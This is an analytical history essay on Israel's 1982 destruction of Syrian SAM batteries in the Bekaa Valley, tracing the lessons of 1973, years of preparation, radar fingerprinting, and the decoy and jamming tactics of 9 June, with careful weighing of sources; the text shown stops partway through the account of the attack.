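# Israel's 1982 defeat of Syrian air defences in the Bekaa Valley, and whether preparation can win a countermeasure contest outright

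## Radar-guided missiles and Israel's problem with them before 1982

On 9 June 1982, three days after Israel invaded Lebanon, the Israeli Air Force attacked the Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, in eastern Lebanon beside the Syrian border. In the operation, named Mole Cricket 19, it used drones, decoys, jamming and missiles to destroy most or all of the batteries in about two hours, and lost no aircraft in the attack. No air force with Western equipment had beaten a Soviet-built missile network before. In the October war of 1973, Arab defences built around the same types of missile had inflicted heavy losses on the Israeli Air Force.

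Military writers classify the attack as suppression of air defences, which means jamming, deceiving or destroying them so that they cannot fire effectively. The effect often wears off after the attackers leave. In the Bekaa, however, Israel prepared for years, struck once, and seemed to have settled the contest. Whether it had done so, and whether its preparation was the reason, depends a good deal on how the missiles worked and on what had gone wrong for Israel in 1973.

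### How a battery hits an aircraft

A SAM battery is a unit of radar, launchers and crew that fires surface-to-air missiles. Syria had three Soviet types of missile in the Bekaa, which NATO labels SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6. The SA-6 was the newest and the only one on tracked vehicles, so its crews could pack up and drive to a new site.

An SA-6 battery is small. According to Air Power Australia, a website on military aviation, one radar vehicle controls four launcher vehicles with three missiles each, so twelve missiles are ready to fire. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *2K12 M2 KUB* (the Soviet name for the system) also lists one radar and four launchers. Four trucks carry three reserve missiles each, according to Air Power Australia, and a regiment groups five batteries with separate search radars and a radar that measures height.

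A search radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the aircraft's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. The crew then checks whether the aircraft is friendly, chooses a target and tracks it continuously with a narrower beam. The SA-6 missile has no radar transmitter, so the radar vehicle lights up the aircraft with a steady beam, and a receiver in the missile's nose steers it towards the reflection. This method is called semi-active homing. According to the Czech Ministry of Defence, a battery can do all of this without outside help and can fire two missiles at one target, each flying at nearly three times the speed of sound.

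This design has two weaknesses. The beam has to stay on the aircraft until the missile arrives, so the crew cannot switch off the radar after firing. All twelve missiles also depend on one vehicle, and if an attacker blinds or destroys it, the crew has only an optical sight.

A radar also gives away its own position. Its pulse spreads out on the way to the aircraft, so the signal arriving there weakens with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out again on the way back, so what the radar receives weakens with the fourth power. Doubling the distance cuts the signal at the aircraft to a quarter and the echo to a sixteenth. This is why an aircraft with a good receiver can usually detect a radar well before the radar crew can detect the aircraft. Bearings taken from two places locate the transmitter at the point where they cross. The frequency and pattern of the pulses identify the type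 of radar, and sometimes the individual set.

### Ways of fighting a radar

Electronic intelligence is information, such as a radar's frequency and location, that one side gets by recording the other's radar signals. The defender's main protection against it is emission control, which means limiting when and how long radars transmit. However, a crew that keeps its radar off cannot use it to guide missiles and gets little realistic practice.

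What the listener learns helps in using the other tools. Jamming means sending radio energy that hides targets from a radar or blocks communications. A jammer covering a wide band of frequencies spreads its power thin, so knowing the right frequency in advance helps a great deal. Chaff is a cloud of thin metallic strips that return their own echoes and clutter the radar picture. A decoy is an object made to look like an aircraft on radar, so that the defender reacts to it. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signal of a working radar.

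These tools work better together. A crew that mistakes a decoy for a bomber will switch on its radar and perhaps use up its ready missiles. An anti-radiation missile can then home on the radar. Shutting the radar down may save it, but the crew then cannot stop the real aircraft for the next few minutes. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary 1988), a case study for the US Air Force's staff college, describes Israel using all of these tools against Syrian crews with poor emission control.

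Each device is a countermeasure, something made to defeat a particular enemy capability, and each gives the enemy a reason to develop an answer. The contest can be divided into rounds, each lasting from one side's use of a new measure until the other side has an effective answer. A side wins a round decisively if its opponent cannot restore the lost capability in time to affect the campaign. By this modest standard, a defender who recovers two years later has still lost decisively if the campaign ended in the first week.

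In June 1967 Israeli pilots destroyed most of the Egyptian and Syrian air forces on the ground in one morning. Egypt and Syria responded by building aircraft shelters and spare runways and, above all, by buying anti-aircraft missiles. David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli Air Force in 1982, writes in his chapter of *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982* that Egypt broke the August 1970 ceasefire, which ended the fighting along the Suez Canal, by moving missiles right up to the water. Israel let this stand because it "did not have a decisive answer" to them. Ivry adds that Israel acquired American jamming techniques from the Vietnam War and worked out tactics, but did not manage to develop weapons for destroying the batteries. Meanwhile, Egypt and Syria received 25 SA-6 battalions in 1972 and 1973, according to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975).

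### October 1973

The Israeli Air Force had planned to begin any war by attacking missile sites and air bases. Ivry recalls that it had asked for 48 hours to do this and that the general staff was sympathetic. But Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise on 6 October 1973, and the army needed air support at once. Pilots had to fly before anyone had suppressed the missiles, and a hasty attack on the Syrian batteries on 7 October failed.

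In the first three days the air force lost 50 aircraft in about 1,220 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), which draws on an interview with Ivry. A document from the time supports the loss figure. Doyle's *The Yom Kippur War* (2016) recounts that on the morning of 9 October the Israeli ambassador told the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that 49 aircraft had been lost, including 28 Skyhawks and 14 Phantoms, the main attack types. The loss rate was about four per cent per sortie, which gives an aircraft little more than a one in three chance of surviving 25 sorties.

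Losses did not stay that high. The CIA's *Israel-Lebanon* (1983), a set of talking points, counts 108 Israeli aircraft lost over the whole war, about three quarters of them to missiles and guns. Most fell in the first days. The earlier CIA report puts Israeli loss rates below those of 1967, when the Arab states had only rudimentary air defences. It warns that its information was flawed and incomplete, but it argues persuasively that the missiles had more effect by disrupting attacks than by shooting aircraft down. On the Golan Heights, where Israel faced Syria, pilots kept so far from the Syrian defences that Israeli troops hardly saw their own aircraft.

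The missiles had kept the air force from doing its job in the days when the army needed it most, though they had not destroyed it. Israel's best remedy during the war came from the ground. In mid-October Israeli tanks crossed the Suez Canal and overran missile sites on the far bank. After that, Doyle reports, the air force lost only four aircraft in 2,261 strike sorties on that front. Over the Golan, Israel never fully broke the Syrian defences.

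Ezer Weizman, a former air force commander who later became defence minister and then president, summed up the mood in a phrase that Israelis kept repeating: "The missile bent the wing of the fighter plane." Ivry quotes it in *Airpower in 20th Century* and adds that the air force lost standing as a result, while money and manpower went to the ground forces. The air force therefore had institutional as well as military reasons to want an answer to the missiles, and it spent the next nine years working on one.

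### The missiles in the Bekaa

Syrian troops had been in Lebanon since 1976, when they intervened in its civil war. Israel backed Christian militias there and flew over the country almost daily to attack and photograph the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which was shelling northern Israel from Lebanese territory. According to Time's *The U.S. seeks a solution to the missile confrontation in Lebanon*, published in May 1981, Israel and the United States had agreed on "red lines" for Syria, including a ban on Syrian missiles in Lebanon. Simcha Dinitz, a former Israeli ambassador who said he had helped negotiate the terms, conceded that Syria had never consented to them.

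In late April 1981 Israeli fighters shot down two Syrian helicopters over Lebanon. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Diplomatic Efforts Underway to Avoid Possible Israeli-Syrian Clash* that the Israelis meant this as a warning to Syria not to use helicopters against Christians in the mountains and in the town of Zahle. Prime Minister Menachem Begin called the helicopters gunships, but the Israeli military correspondent Zeev Schiff reported that they had been carrying equipment. Within days Syria moved SA-6 batteries into the Bekaa.

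President Hafez Assad said that the missiles were there to protect Syrian forces, which was probably part of the reason. Syrian fighters had tried to interfere with Israeli flights over Lebanon in the preceding years and had lost nearly every time. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that the Syrians turned to missiles because they knew they could not compete in air combat. *Time* suggested that Assad also had political motives. He was isolated in the Arab world for supporting Iran against Iraq, and crews had lined the missiles up beside the Beirut–Damascus highway with no camouflage, which suggests that he wanted people to see them. The move should not have surprised anyone in Israel, since an Israeli official admitted to having expected it when the order went out to strike the helicopters.

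Some Western experts wondered at the time why Israel protested so loudly about the missiles in the Bekaa, since American jamming equipment had confounded the SA-6 in 1973. Israel replied that it could not accept any threat to its reconnaissance flights. Ivry worried more that the missiles would also limit air cover for any ground operation in Lebanon.

Israel waited more than a year to attack the missiles. Begin first set a strike for 30 April 1981, but bad weather stopped it. President Ronald Reagan then asked for time for diplomacy, and Begin agreed to hold off for "a reasonable period". The American envoy Philip Habib began travelling between the capitals, but he never got the missiles removed. The air force was also preparing to bomb the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq, which it did on 7 June 1981. Under its peace treaty with Egypt, Israel was due to leave the last of the Sinai in April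 1982, and Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this made the political situation "very delicate". David Gordon writes that some observers thought American pressure not to endanger the Sinai withdrawal was one of the things that had held Israel back from invading Lebanon.

By late May 1981, Israel had lost three reconnaissance drones over Lebanon since the crisis began, the latest to missiles fired from inside Syria (NZPA-Reuter's *Syrians down Israeli drone*). In January 1982, Syrian troops reportedly fired two missiles at Israeli aircraft over the Bekaa and missed. NZPA-Reuter's *Syrians fire on Israeli fighters* described the incident as a possible end to six months of calm.

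Israeli troops invaded Lebanon on 6 June 1982 to drive the PLO back from the border, and within days their advance was bringing supporting aircraft and helicopters into range of the Bekaa batteries. How urgently Israel needed to deal with the missiles depends on which war plan one thinks it was following. Clary describes three rival plans. The most limited stopped 40 kilometres inside Lebanon and avoided the Syrians. The most ambitious, favoured by the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, meant war with both the PLO and Syria. By the end of the second day Sharon had convinced the government that the batteries threatened aircraft operating west of the valley and would hold up an advance on Beirut. The batteries did endanger aircraft supporting troops that far north, but Sharon's preference for a deeper advance had helped create that danger.

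### The evidence

Much about the operation remains secret, and the published accounts are less independent of one another than they look. Ivry, who directed the attack and had reason to be proud of it, both wrote the chapter and gave the interview behind the magazine article, so the two count as one witness. The American staff studies rest on open sources. Clary notes that Israel had not declassified its activities, and he relies on electronics trade magazines and earlier staff studies, including one that Colonel Gordon Clarke and colleagues wrote at the National War College in 1983. Where such studies agree, they may be repeating one another. The accounts also differ on basic facts. Clary writes that the Israelis destroyed 17 of 19 sites, all SA-6, in ten minutes, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they destroyed all 19, of three types, within two hours. Declassified intelligence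 papers offer a partial check, but in the CIA talking points of 1983 censors withheld the two pages after the first page on the air war. Press reports from the time are no more reliable on detail. Time reported that Phantoms shot down the two helicopters, but a newspaper story of 1 May 1981 in the New Zealand archive Papers Past credits F-15s, and later histories credit F-16s. None of these sources is Syrian. The broad course of events is well attested, but exact counts, timings and technical claims deserve more caution, especially where they come from a manufacturer or the winning side.

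## Nine years of Israeli preparation

The Israeli Air Force recorded its lessons from the 1973 war in a document dated 30 January 1974, about three months after the ceasefire. Its commander, Benjamin Peled, approved the text. As Ivry recounts in *Airpower in 20th Century*, the chapter on weapons called for a "surface-to-air missile operation system", with the emphasis on "system". A better bomb or missile would not be enough unless intelligence, command and control, communications and training worked together with it. Those five parts can serve as a definition of preparation in this case. Israel could build some of them before Syria moved missile batteries into the Bekaa in April 1981, but it could start on others only afterwards.

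### From a lesson to a method

Israel had also prepared before the 1973 war. In 1972 Itzik Ben-Israel, a captain in the air force's operations research branch, shared a national defence prize for a way to release a bomb from a climbing Phantom so that the crew could hit a battery without flying over it. Meir Finkel, a retired Israeli brigadier general who has studied both periods, writes in *Developing the Response to Surface-to-Air Missiles* (2022) that the air force entered the war with considerable confidence in its abilities but some unease about gaps in its knowledge of the SA-6. Effort alone therefore explains little, and what the earlier preparation left out matters more.

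Above all, it had left out fresh intelligence. In *Force Design for Operation "Mole Cricket 19"* (2019), which draws on air force archives and interviews, Finkel blames the failures of 1973 mainly on batteries that had moved since the Israelis located them, and on an approach route within missile range. Amos Amir, who headed air force operations after the war, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* (2016) that pilots would fly to the reported coordinates and find no battery there.

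The air force had also left its jamming specialists out of the planning. Eliahu Yitzhaki, who commanded the electronic warfare division in 1982, told the newspaper that on 17 October 1973 the air force sent four aircraft to attack missile sites by flying in low and climbing briefly to strike. Missiles hit all four, and six airmen were killed or captured. The planners included the electronic warfare division in the next raid, the aircraft flew high, and none was hit. Yitzhaki dates the "revolution" from that raid. However, he had reason to favour his own branch, and Israeli tanks were overrunning missile sites on the same front that week, so jamming may not fully explain the raid's success.

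Agreement on the lesson did not produce a plan. Finkel found that many aircrew and officers drew the opposite conclusion from the war, that the air force could not fight the missiles directly and should learn to bomb as well as it could while the missiles were still working. In January 1975 Aviem Sella, a major who headed an attack-planning section, heard this view from hundreds of reservists at an air base. Near the end he went up to the stage and told them that he knew more about the missiles than they did and that the problem had a solution.

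Sella's solution in January 1974 was mostly about flying. In a paper he circulated that month, he analysed the SA-6 and proposed three steps. The pilot should choose a route that avoided detection, use manoeuvre and chaff to stop the radar operator from keeping a lock on the aircraft, and then hit the radar. Sella wanted a dummy SA-6 battery at or near every air base, so that every pilot could find and attack it every day or two on the way home to land. He also urged crews to make better use of warning equipment that they had stopped trusting. The paper did not include a central command system or a wider plan for electronic warfare, which came later in 1975. It seems to have mainly listed things that nobody yet knew how to do.

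### The command cell

The air force needed a way to get intelligence about a missile battery to an aircraft that could hit it before it moved. Amir recalls taking Sella and a colleague to a room one floor below the commander's post in the underground headquarters in Tel Aviv and telling them to build a command cell there for attacking missiles. The cell was to receive the batteries' current positions rather than ones that were ten hours old.

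The cell, founded in 1974, broke with the air force's practice of controlling everything in the air from one centre. It had its own commander, intelligence officer, air controller and electronic warfare officer, as well as planners who each specialised in a different Syrian missile brigade. Sella was its first commander.

In the first drill, in early 1975, an Israeli anti-aircraft unit drove around the desert near Dimona imitating a Syrian battery, while the cell tried to find it and direct an attack using paper and boards. The drill failed because the staff could not keep up. Sella and Ben-Israel asked the air force's computer unit to automate the work, and its commander said this would take five years, two hundred people and millions in funding. The head of the air division turned the proposal down.

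The two officers went outside the air force instead. Sella had visited an army exercise to see how artillery commanders handled hundreds of guns and changing targets at once. There he heard of computer specialists at the Weizmann Institute, a research centre south of Tel Aviv. Its chief programmer, Menachem Kraus, said he could build a prototype in three weeks. A working system took about half a year. When Peled came to see it in the summer of 1975, the power failed and the computer crashed. He waited, watched the system for an hour, and said he wanted it "tomorrow morning", exactly as it was.

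Kraus then had to prove the system in a large exercise. The air force owned no suitable screens, so his team borrowed three from the institute and three more that a health insurance fund had ordered. Officers worried that a computer crash would leave them with no record of where anything was, so the computer printed its contents every five minutes. After a few hours the staff ran out of room for the paper and asked for the printing to stop. By 1976 the system, which Ben-Israel named Periscope, had won an air force prize and was presumably working.

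Finkel quotes Gideon Hoshen, a former head of air force intelligence research, on the method that developed around the cell. Phantoms wait in holding patterns facing the missile belt. An intelligence team follows the batteries in real time, locates one and marks it on an aerial photograph. The command cell passes the position to a waiting crew, which releases a gliding bomb with a camera in its nose. The navigator steers the bomb into the vehicle that controls the battery's fire. The Jerusalem Post gives the bomb's range as 40 kilometres, which kept the aircraft outside the range of an SA-6.

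Hoshen counts three innovations here: the intelligence team, the command cell, and electronics small enough to put a computer in a bomb, of which only the last is a weapon. The intelligence team gave trouble longest. Yonatan Lerner, who took charge of it in 1981, found in simulations that reports arrived so fast that the room turned into a "cacophony" unless everyone kept to strict reporting rules. An attempt to computerise the reports made things worse, because the designers had copied the manual procedure and messages piled up. Lerner told them to redo it, and in June 1982 the team still worked by hand. Without the simulations, the air force might have discovered the bottleneck only during the attack.

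The cell moved into a new command post in April 1982, and its staff began drilling there at once. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, they exercised many times, with and without aircraft in the air. Ivry credits Sella and Ben-Israel with leading the team, while Finkel names Major Yitzhak Amitai as the cell's commander from May 1980. Both accounts are probably right, since Sella was by then head of operations, above the cell in the chain of command.

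### Learning the individual batteries

Israel could have used all of this in a war anywhere on the Syrian front. Syria moved missiles into the Bekaa in April 1981, and Israel then studied those particular batteries for more than thirteen months.

Drones collected much of the intelligence. According to Clary, the Mastiff carried a stabilised television camera and a panoramic still camera, while the Scout carried receivers that recorded radar signals. Both could send their data straight to command posts on the ground or in the air. Stephens (2018) writes in *Eighty to nil* that in the months before the war Israel flew drones into the valley to get the Syrian radars to switch on, plotted the batteries from the results and compiled a library of signals. He adds that manned reconnaissance flights and American satellite images supplied more intelligence. The loss of three drones by late May 1981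 suggests that the drone flights were risky, but they had no pilots on board.

The recordings let Israel tell apart radars of the same model, a technique called fingerprinting. Technicians could then tune jammers and anti-radiation missiles to individual radars. Fingerprinting also lets a listener identify which battery has moved as soon as its radar transmits from a new site.

A declassified CIA document, *Probable Syrian Counter-Antiradiation Missile Tactics Syria-Lebanon Border SAM Site S25* (23 July 1982), supports the central claim. Six weeks after the attack, American imagery analysts wrote in it that Israel had obtained "specific and unique parameters" of Syrian radars. They believed this had let the Israelis fingerprint each radar and had made their missiles more effective. The analysts had access to secret American intercepts, so they did not depend on the trade magazines that Clary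 used. They did not say how Israel had made the recordings, so the drones' contribution is less certain than the fingerprinting itself.

Israel may have had another source of intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a claim by the American investigative journalist Seymour Hersh, in his 1991 book *The Samson Option*, that clandestine operations in May 1982 yielded a wealth of data on the missiles' frequencies and radar coverage, which later helped Israeli electronic warfare in the Bekaa. No other account of the preparation used here repeats the claim. Ivry told the magazine only that the intelligence effort was "an enormous one", which neither confirms nor excludes it. If Hersh is right, the drones had missed something important in a year of flying, and Israel filled the gap just weeks before the war.

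Ivry also said of a radar that "you cannot jam it when you want to get information". Jamming spoils the recording and shows the crew what the jammer can do. It therefore made sense for Israel to leave the radars in the Bekaa alone during the long period of collection and let their crews practise.

### Rehearsal and false alarms

While the drones watched the real batteries, aircrews spent months before the war flying practice attacks on dummy copies in the Negev desert, in southern Israel. The air force also simulated the jamming of radio links between fighters and the ground. According to Clary, exercises for an attack on the Bekaa began in April 1981, the month the missiles arrived. Ivry writes that Lebanon was only one version of the general plan but became the focus of training, which included live practice of the Lebanon scenario without releasing weapons.

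Practice did not convince everyone. The Jerusalem Post names two doubters among the pilots, one of them Dan Halutz, who later commanded the air force and then the whole Israeli military. Avi Barber, whose Phantom squadron took part, had no such doubts, but only about half of its crews trained for the new method. The other half stood ready, if it failed, to bomb the batteries in the traditional way, which had led to heavy Israeli losses in 1973.

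Over the same thirteen months, the Israeli army also held repeated exercises on the northern border that resembled the opening of an invasion. Clary, citing a 1984 article by Major Mark Ewig of the US Air Force, says that the PLO and the Syrians reacted to the first five, fearing an attack, but made no real response to the next three. The ninth was the invasion. Ewig calls the result "alert fatigue", in which each false alarm takes effort to answer and leads the defender to think the next one is probably false too.

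This trick concerned the ground invasion of 6 June, so its importance to the air attack is easy to overstate. By the time the air force attacked the missiles, Syrian and Israeli troops had been fighting for two days, and the missile crews knew that a war was on. If habit made them less alert, the drones were the more likely cause, because they had been overhead for a year without anything following. Clary thinks the slow Mastiffs and Scouts probably met with the usual disinterest on the day, but he is guessing at what Syrian operators felt and cites no Syrian source.

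The exercises also show how early Israel had a large operation in mind. Clary dates the start of planning to a year and a half before the invasion. American intelligence agencies, in CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), date it to at least two years before. Either way, planning began before Syria moved its missiles into the valley, so the air force probably knew it might have to support an army in Lebanon before it knew it would face SA-6s there.

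### Planned margins

Ivry wanted room for error, and the air force wanted the best possible result. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, the air force doubled the number and power of its jammers and planned to drop twice as much chaff as its operations researchers had calculated it needed. Ivry attributes this to "the trauma of Yom Kippur", meaning the 1973 war.

It applied the same thinking to bombs. Each Phantom carried two one-ton guided bombs, and the plan allotted four bombs to each battery. The Jerusalem Post reports a price of a million dollars per bomb, so the bombs for nineteen batteries would cost 76 million dollars. A made-up example shows why this could still be sensible. Suppose each bomb has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. Two bombs then destroy a given battery 91 per cent of the time, but the chance of destroying all nineteen is only about one in six. With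 four bombs per battery, the chance of destroying each one rises above 99 per cent, and the chance of destroying all nineteen is about six in seven. The chance of destroying all nineteen is what matters to a force that means to fly freely afterwards, because one surviving battery can still shoot.

The calculation assumes that bombs miss independently. If the Syrians had found a way to blind the cameras, or low cloud had covered the valley, all four bombs might have failed together, and eight would have been no better. Adding a different method protects better against such a failure than adding more of the same bombs, and Barber's second group of crews provided that method.

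Ivry also required a margin of safety in damage reports. The command cell could count a battery as destroyed only after two separate confirmations. Smoke or a misleading camera angle might make a damaged battery look destroyed, and the next aircraft would then fly over a battery that could still fire. The rule took time and reconnaissance effort, which were both short that day.

### The decision to wait

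On Monday 7 June, the second day of the invasion, Israeli and Syrian troops clashed in eastern Lebanon, and the army's Northern Command asked for the missiles to be attacked on Tuesday. Ivry had learned that Syria was about to change its air defences, and he recommended to Sharon and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, that they wait another 24 hours to see where the batteries ended up. Eitan supported him and Sharon agreed. Ivry still had nearly a hundred aircraft, most of them Phantoms, armed and set aside in case events forced an attack on Tuesday.

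That night Syria moved SA-6 batteries from the Golan Heights to Lebanon. The Israeli plan had covered 14 sites, and drones now found five more batteries on their way into the valley. Waiting had added targets, but an attack on Tuesday would have come while some batteries were on the road and others had just reached sites the planners had not marked. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that he was very happy to have waited.

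He also reasoned that Assad did not expect a general war, since he would not otherwise have moved batteries that guarded the approach to Damascus. Israel could therefore attack the missiles in Lebanon with less fear of starting one. The inference was plausible and helped persuade the military leadership to recommend the attack on Tuesday night, though Ivry tells the story with hindsight. Besides patience, another reason for the delay was Northern Command's claim that it could reach the Beirut–Damascus road by Tuesday, which would have met its goals without an attack on the missiles.

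### What would have worked elsewhere

The marked photographs, the approach routes and the allotment of bombs to sites were useful only against the batteries in the Bekaa. Knowledge of positions also went out of date fastest, since an SA-6 crew could make a year of photographs useless by driving to a new site. The radar recordings would have stayed useful longer, because a radar keeps its peculiarities when it moves. A recording remains useful until the crew changes the settings or technicians replace the parts that produce those peculiarities.

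Other work applied to any SA-6, regardless of who owned it or where it was. This included Sella's analysis of how the missile system's radar locks on to an aircraft, practice against dummy batteries, and much of the work on jamming.

The command cell, Periscope, the intelligence team, the drones and the guided bombs would have been useful against almost any radar-guided battery. Finkel gives good evidence that Israel built the control system for a bigger task than the one it faced. The air force had been preparing for a full war with Syria, in which it would have to strike dozens of mobile batteries at once. The batteries it attacked in June 1982 stood still, as Lerner points out, and the cell did not need everything Periscope could do.

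The five batteries that arrived late, about a quarter of the target list, came closest to testing Israel's general preparations rather than its study of particular sites. Israel may well have recorded their radars on the Golan, but it had not studied them for long at their new sites. Ivry fitted them into the plan on the morning of 9 June. Without a way to track batteries and pass on their positions, a plan based on a year's study of 14 fixed sites would have been badly out of date before the first aircraft took off.

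American officers who studied the war doubted that others could copy Israel's preparation. In *The 1982 Israeli War in Lebanon*, Clarke and colleagues (1983) list the opportunity to plan, train and watch the enemy's forces among the conditions that made most of the lessons peculiar to Israel. According to the American intelligence memorandum of 1984, some Israeli tactics in Lebanon would not suit open warfare on the Golan Heights, though the declassified text does not identify them. In Finkel's account, however, the air force had designed its system for just such a war. The two views are compatible if Israel built the system through nine years of general work and fine-tuned it during thirteen months beside an enemy who stayed in place. On the Golan, Israel would have had the same system but perhaps much less chance to fine-tune it.

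## The attack of 9 June 1982, step by step

On the morning of Wednesday 9 June the air force had its plan and aircraft ready, but no permission to attack. Sharon was to ask the cabinet for it that morning. Ivry expected approval by 10:00 and planned to strike at noon. Sharon took Amos Amir, who had just left his post as head of the air division, to the meeting to answer technical questions, and Amir kept in touch with Ivry during the discussion. When it became clear that ministers would not decide by 10:00, Ivry moved the attack to 14:00 so that nobody would have to work under pressure, as he recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century*.

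Ivry's chapter puts the cabinet's decision after 11:00, while Air & Space Forces Magazine, which interviewed him, puts it shortly after 10:00. Either way, the air force had more than two hours before the attack, and Ivry spent part of that time phoning base commanders to check that they were ready. He compares the mood to the wait before a school-leaving exam, with his staff having studied the material for years but not seen the questions. Clarke and colleagues say the attack started at 15:00, but 14:00 is the safer figure because Ivry set the hour himself.

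Two teams directed the battle from the headquarters in Tel Aviv. Sella and Ben-Israel ran the attack on the missiles from the command cell. By then, according to Finkel, the cell controlled jamming, artillery fire and a ground unit as well as the strike squadrons. Ivry sat one floor above and concentrated on the Syrian fighters, because he thought surprises were most likely there. He wanted the cell to work as calmly as in a drill, and he writes that its staff did not know an air battle was under way. Clarke and colleagues instead place central control with a regional unit in the north. Ivry was at the headquarters, so his account of who made the decisions is probably right, though a northern unit may well have passed them on to the pilots.

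Ivry monitored the valley using radar aircraft and drones with video cameras, and he could speak to pilots by radio. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his single squadron had too few drones, but that it could keep at least two in the air all the time. He had decided to attack that morning only if Israel knew where every battery was, and he says it did.

### Provoking the radars and watching them

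The attack opened with drones. Some provoked the Syrian crews into switching on their radars and firing, while others watched the batteries through cameras and recorded their signals. Decoys should look like fighters on radar and be expendable, while surveillance drones can be slow but should preferably survive.

Accounts differ on which drones served as bait. Some later accounts name the Mastiff, the camera drone that Israel had been flying over the valley for a year. The magazine reports that drones went in first to make the batteries turn on their radars, but does not name a type. Clary thinks the first drones over the valley were probably Mastiffs and Scouts, which rechecked the batteries' positions and frequencies and drew some radar activity. In his account, a large force of air-launched Samsons and ground-launched Delilahs then did most of the provoking. On radar, their speed and appearance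 were closer to those of attacking aircraft.

Clary's version is more convincing. A squadron that could keep only about two drones in the air could not have looked like a large raid. Radar also shows an object's speed, and the Syrian crews had had a year to get used to the slow Mastiffs and Scouts. Besides, Ivry needed the camera drones for the rest of the afternoon. Clarke and colleagues partly support Clary, describing a large force of gliding and powered drones with electronic enhancement, presumably devices that strengthened the drones' small radar echoes. However, Clary used their study, so the two accounts are not independent.

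The decoys came from the south and west. According to both American studies, this put the afternoon sun behind them, which dazzled crews who tried to aim with their optical sights and made them rely on radar. This may well have helped, but the plan cannot have depended on it, because Ivry had first planned to attack at noon, when the June sun is almost overhead in Lebanon. The sun was probably behind the decoys partly because the slow cabinet meeting delayed the attack.

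Until 14:00 a few Syrian fighters had been patrolling their side of the border. When the attack began, their controllers turned them east and told them to land at once. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that within five minutes no Syrian aircraft were in the air. This made sense for a force that trusted its missiles, because with no friendly aircraft about, a battery could fire at anything that flew without identifying it first. But skipping that check also made it easier for the decoys to draw fire.

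### The radar crew's dilemma

A Syrian crew had to decide whether to transmit or stay silent, without knowing whether the approaching objects were aircraft or decoys.

| | The object is a real aircraft | The object is a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| **The crew transmits** | It can shoot the aircraft down. It also gives anti-radiation missiles a signal to follow. | It wastes missiles and gives anti-radiation missiles a signal to follow. |
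| **The crew stays silent** | It cannot guide missiles by radar, and the aircraft can bomb the battery if Israel knows where it is. | It loses nothing to the decoy, but remains exposed to any real aircraft that follow. |

If every object were a real aircraft, a crew would usually do better to transmit, because silence would let the bombers through. With decoys, the crew sometimes takes the same risk by transmitting but has nothing to gain. Silence is still unsafe, because real aircraft are coming too.

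A hypothetical example shows how badly decoys can hurt the defender. Suppose 18 decoys and two Phantoms approach one SA-6 battery, with the Phantoms carrying the four guided bombs that the Israeli plan allotted to each battery. The battery has twelve missiles ready and fires two at each target, so it can engage six targets before reloading. If the crew cannot tell decoys from aircraft and picks targets at random, it will engage both Phantoms only about one time in thirteen. Nearly half the time, it will fire all twelve missiles at decoys. Without the decoys, it could fire at both Phantoms and have eight missiles left.

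If the crew keeps its radar off, the battery will probably not survive the raid. Two of the 20 objects are Phantoms, and both will reach the battery. If each has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a battery that does not fire back, the battery has only a 9 per cent chance of surviving. Keeping the radar off looks sensible only if the crew considers each object separately, since nine out of ten are harmless.

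The example leaves out guns and neighbouring batteries, and it assumes that the decoys are perfect. A crew that could pick out even half of them would do much better. It also assumes that the Phantoms know where to go. Silence would have protected a battery that Israel had not found, since there would have been no signal to home on and no marked photograph to bomb from. If Ivry is right, Israel knew where every battery was on 9 June.

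The SA-6 crews chose to transmit and fire. Clary writes that they distinguished poorly between targets and fired with little discipline. The year of slow drone flights had not prepared them for dozens of objects flying at fighter speed.

### Fifty-seven missiles

Clary also writes that the Syrians launched most of their available missiles at the decoys, citing a 1984 study by Benjamin Lambeth of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. The numbers do not fit well with this account, in which the decoys emptied the launchers and the real aircraft then flew in safely.

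According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, the Syrians fired 57 SA-6 missiles. Clarke and colleagues count 180 SA-6 missiles ready to fire, which matches 15 batteries with twelve each. On those figures, the crews fired just under a third of their ready missiles, and trucks carried more in reserve. If all 19 batteries were SA-6s, as Clary believes, they had 228 ready missiles and fired a quarter of them.

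The figures behind this calculation are uncertain, though. Clarke and colleagues give a range of 40 to 60 SA-6 launchers. At three missiles each, 60 launchers would hold 180 missiles, but 40 would hold only 120. They also list 33 ready missiles of the two older types, which the count of 57 leaves out. If there were only 40 SA-6 launchers and the crews also fired every older missile, the total would be 90 out of 153, or a little over half. "Most" is therefore just possible, but only under favourable assumptions like these.

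The figure of 57 has weak support. The account on Weapons and Warfare gives no source for it, and says the missiles hit one Israeli aircraft but later quotes Ivry as saying that none was damaged. The number may also cover only part of the afternoon.

If it is roughly right, the average SA-6 battery fired about four missiles and had eight left. But the firing may have been uneven. Five batteries close to the decoys' path could have fired nearly all 57 and been reloading while the others had hardly started. Even so, empty launchers probably mattered less than radars that were switched on, because a battery that lost its only radar vehicle could do little with its remaining missiles.

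### Listening before jamming

While the decoys drew fire, a converted Boeing 707 monitored Syrian radar signals. Clary writes that the second phase began when its receivers showed that the radars were fully active and that the batteries were in their first reload cycle. He does not explain how a receiver could detect reloading. A plausible explanation is that the operators heard missile guidance signals start and stop, and inferred that the batteries were reloading.

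The 707 carried both jammers and receivers, and jamming could interfere with receiving. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty was finding out when to jam and when not to. A nearby receiver tuned to the jammed frequency also picks up the noise, which makes it hard to tell whether the radar is still transmitting or has moved to another frequency.

Israel therefore gained by not jamming at first. During the deception, the Syrian crews used their radars as they would in combat, possibly in ways they had never shown in practice, and Israeli receivers could record all of it. Once the strike aircraft were about to come within range, protecting them mattered more than recording more signals. The 707 began to jam, along with jammers on the ground, on CH-53 helicopters and on the strike aircraft, and rockets scattered chaff.

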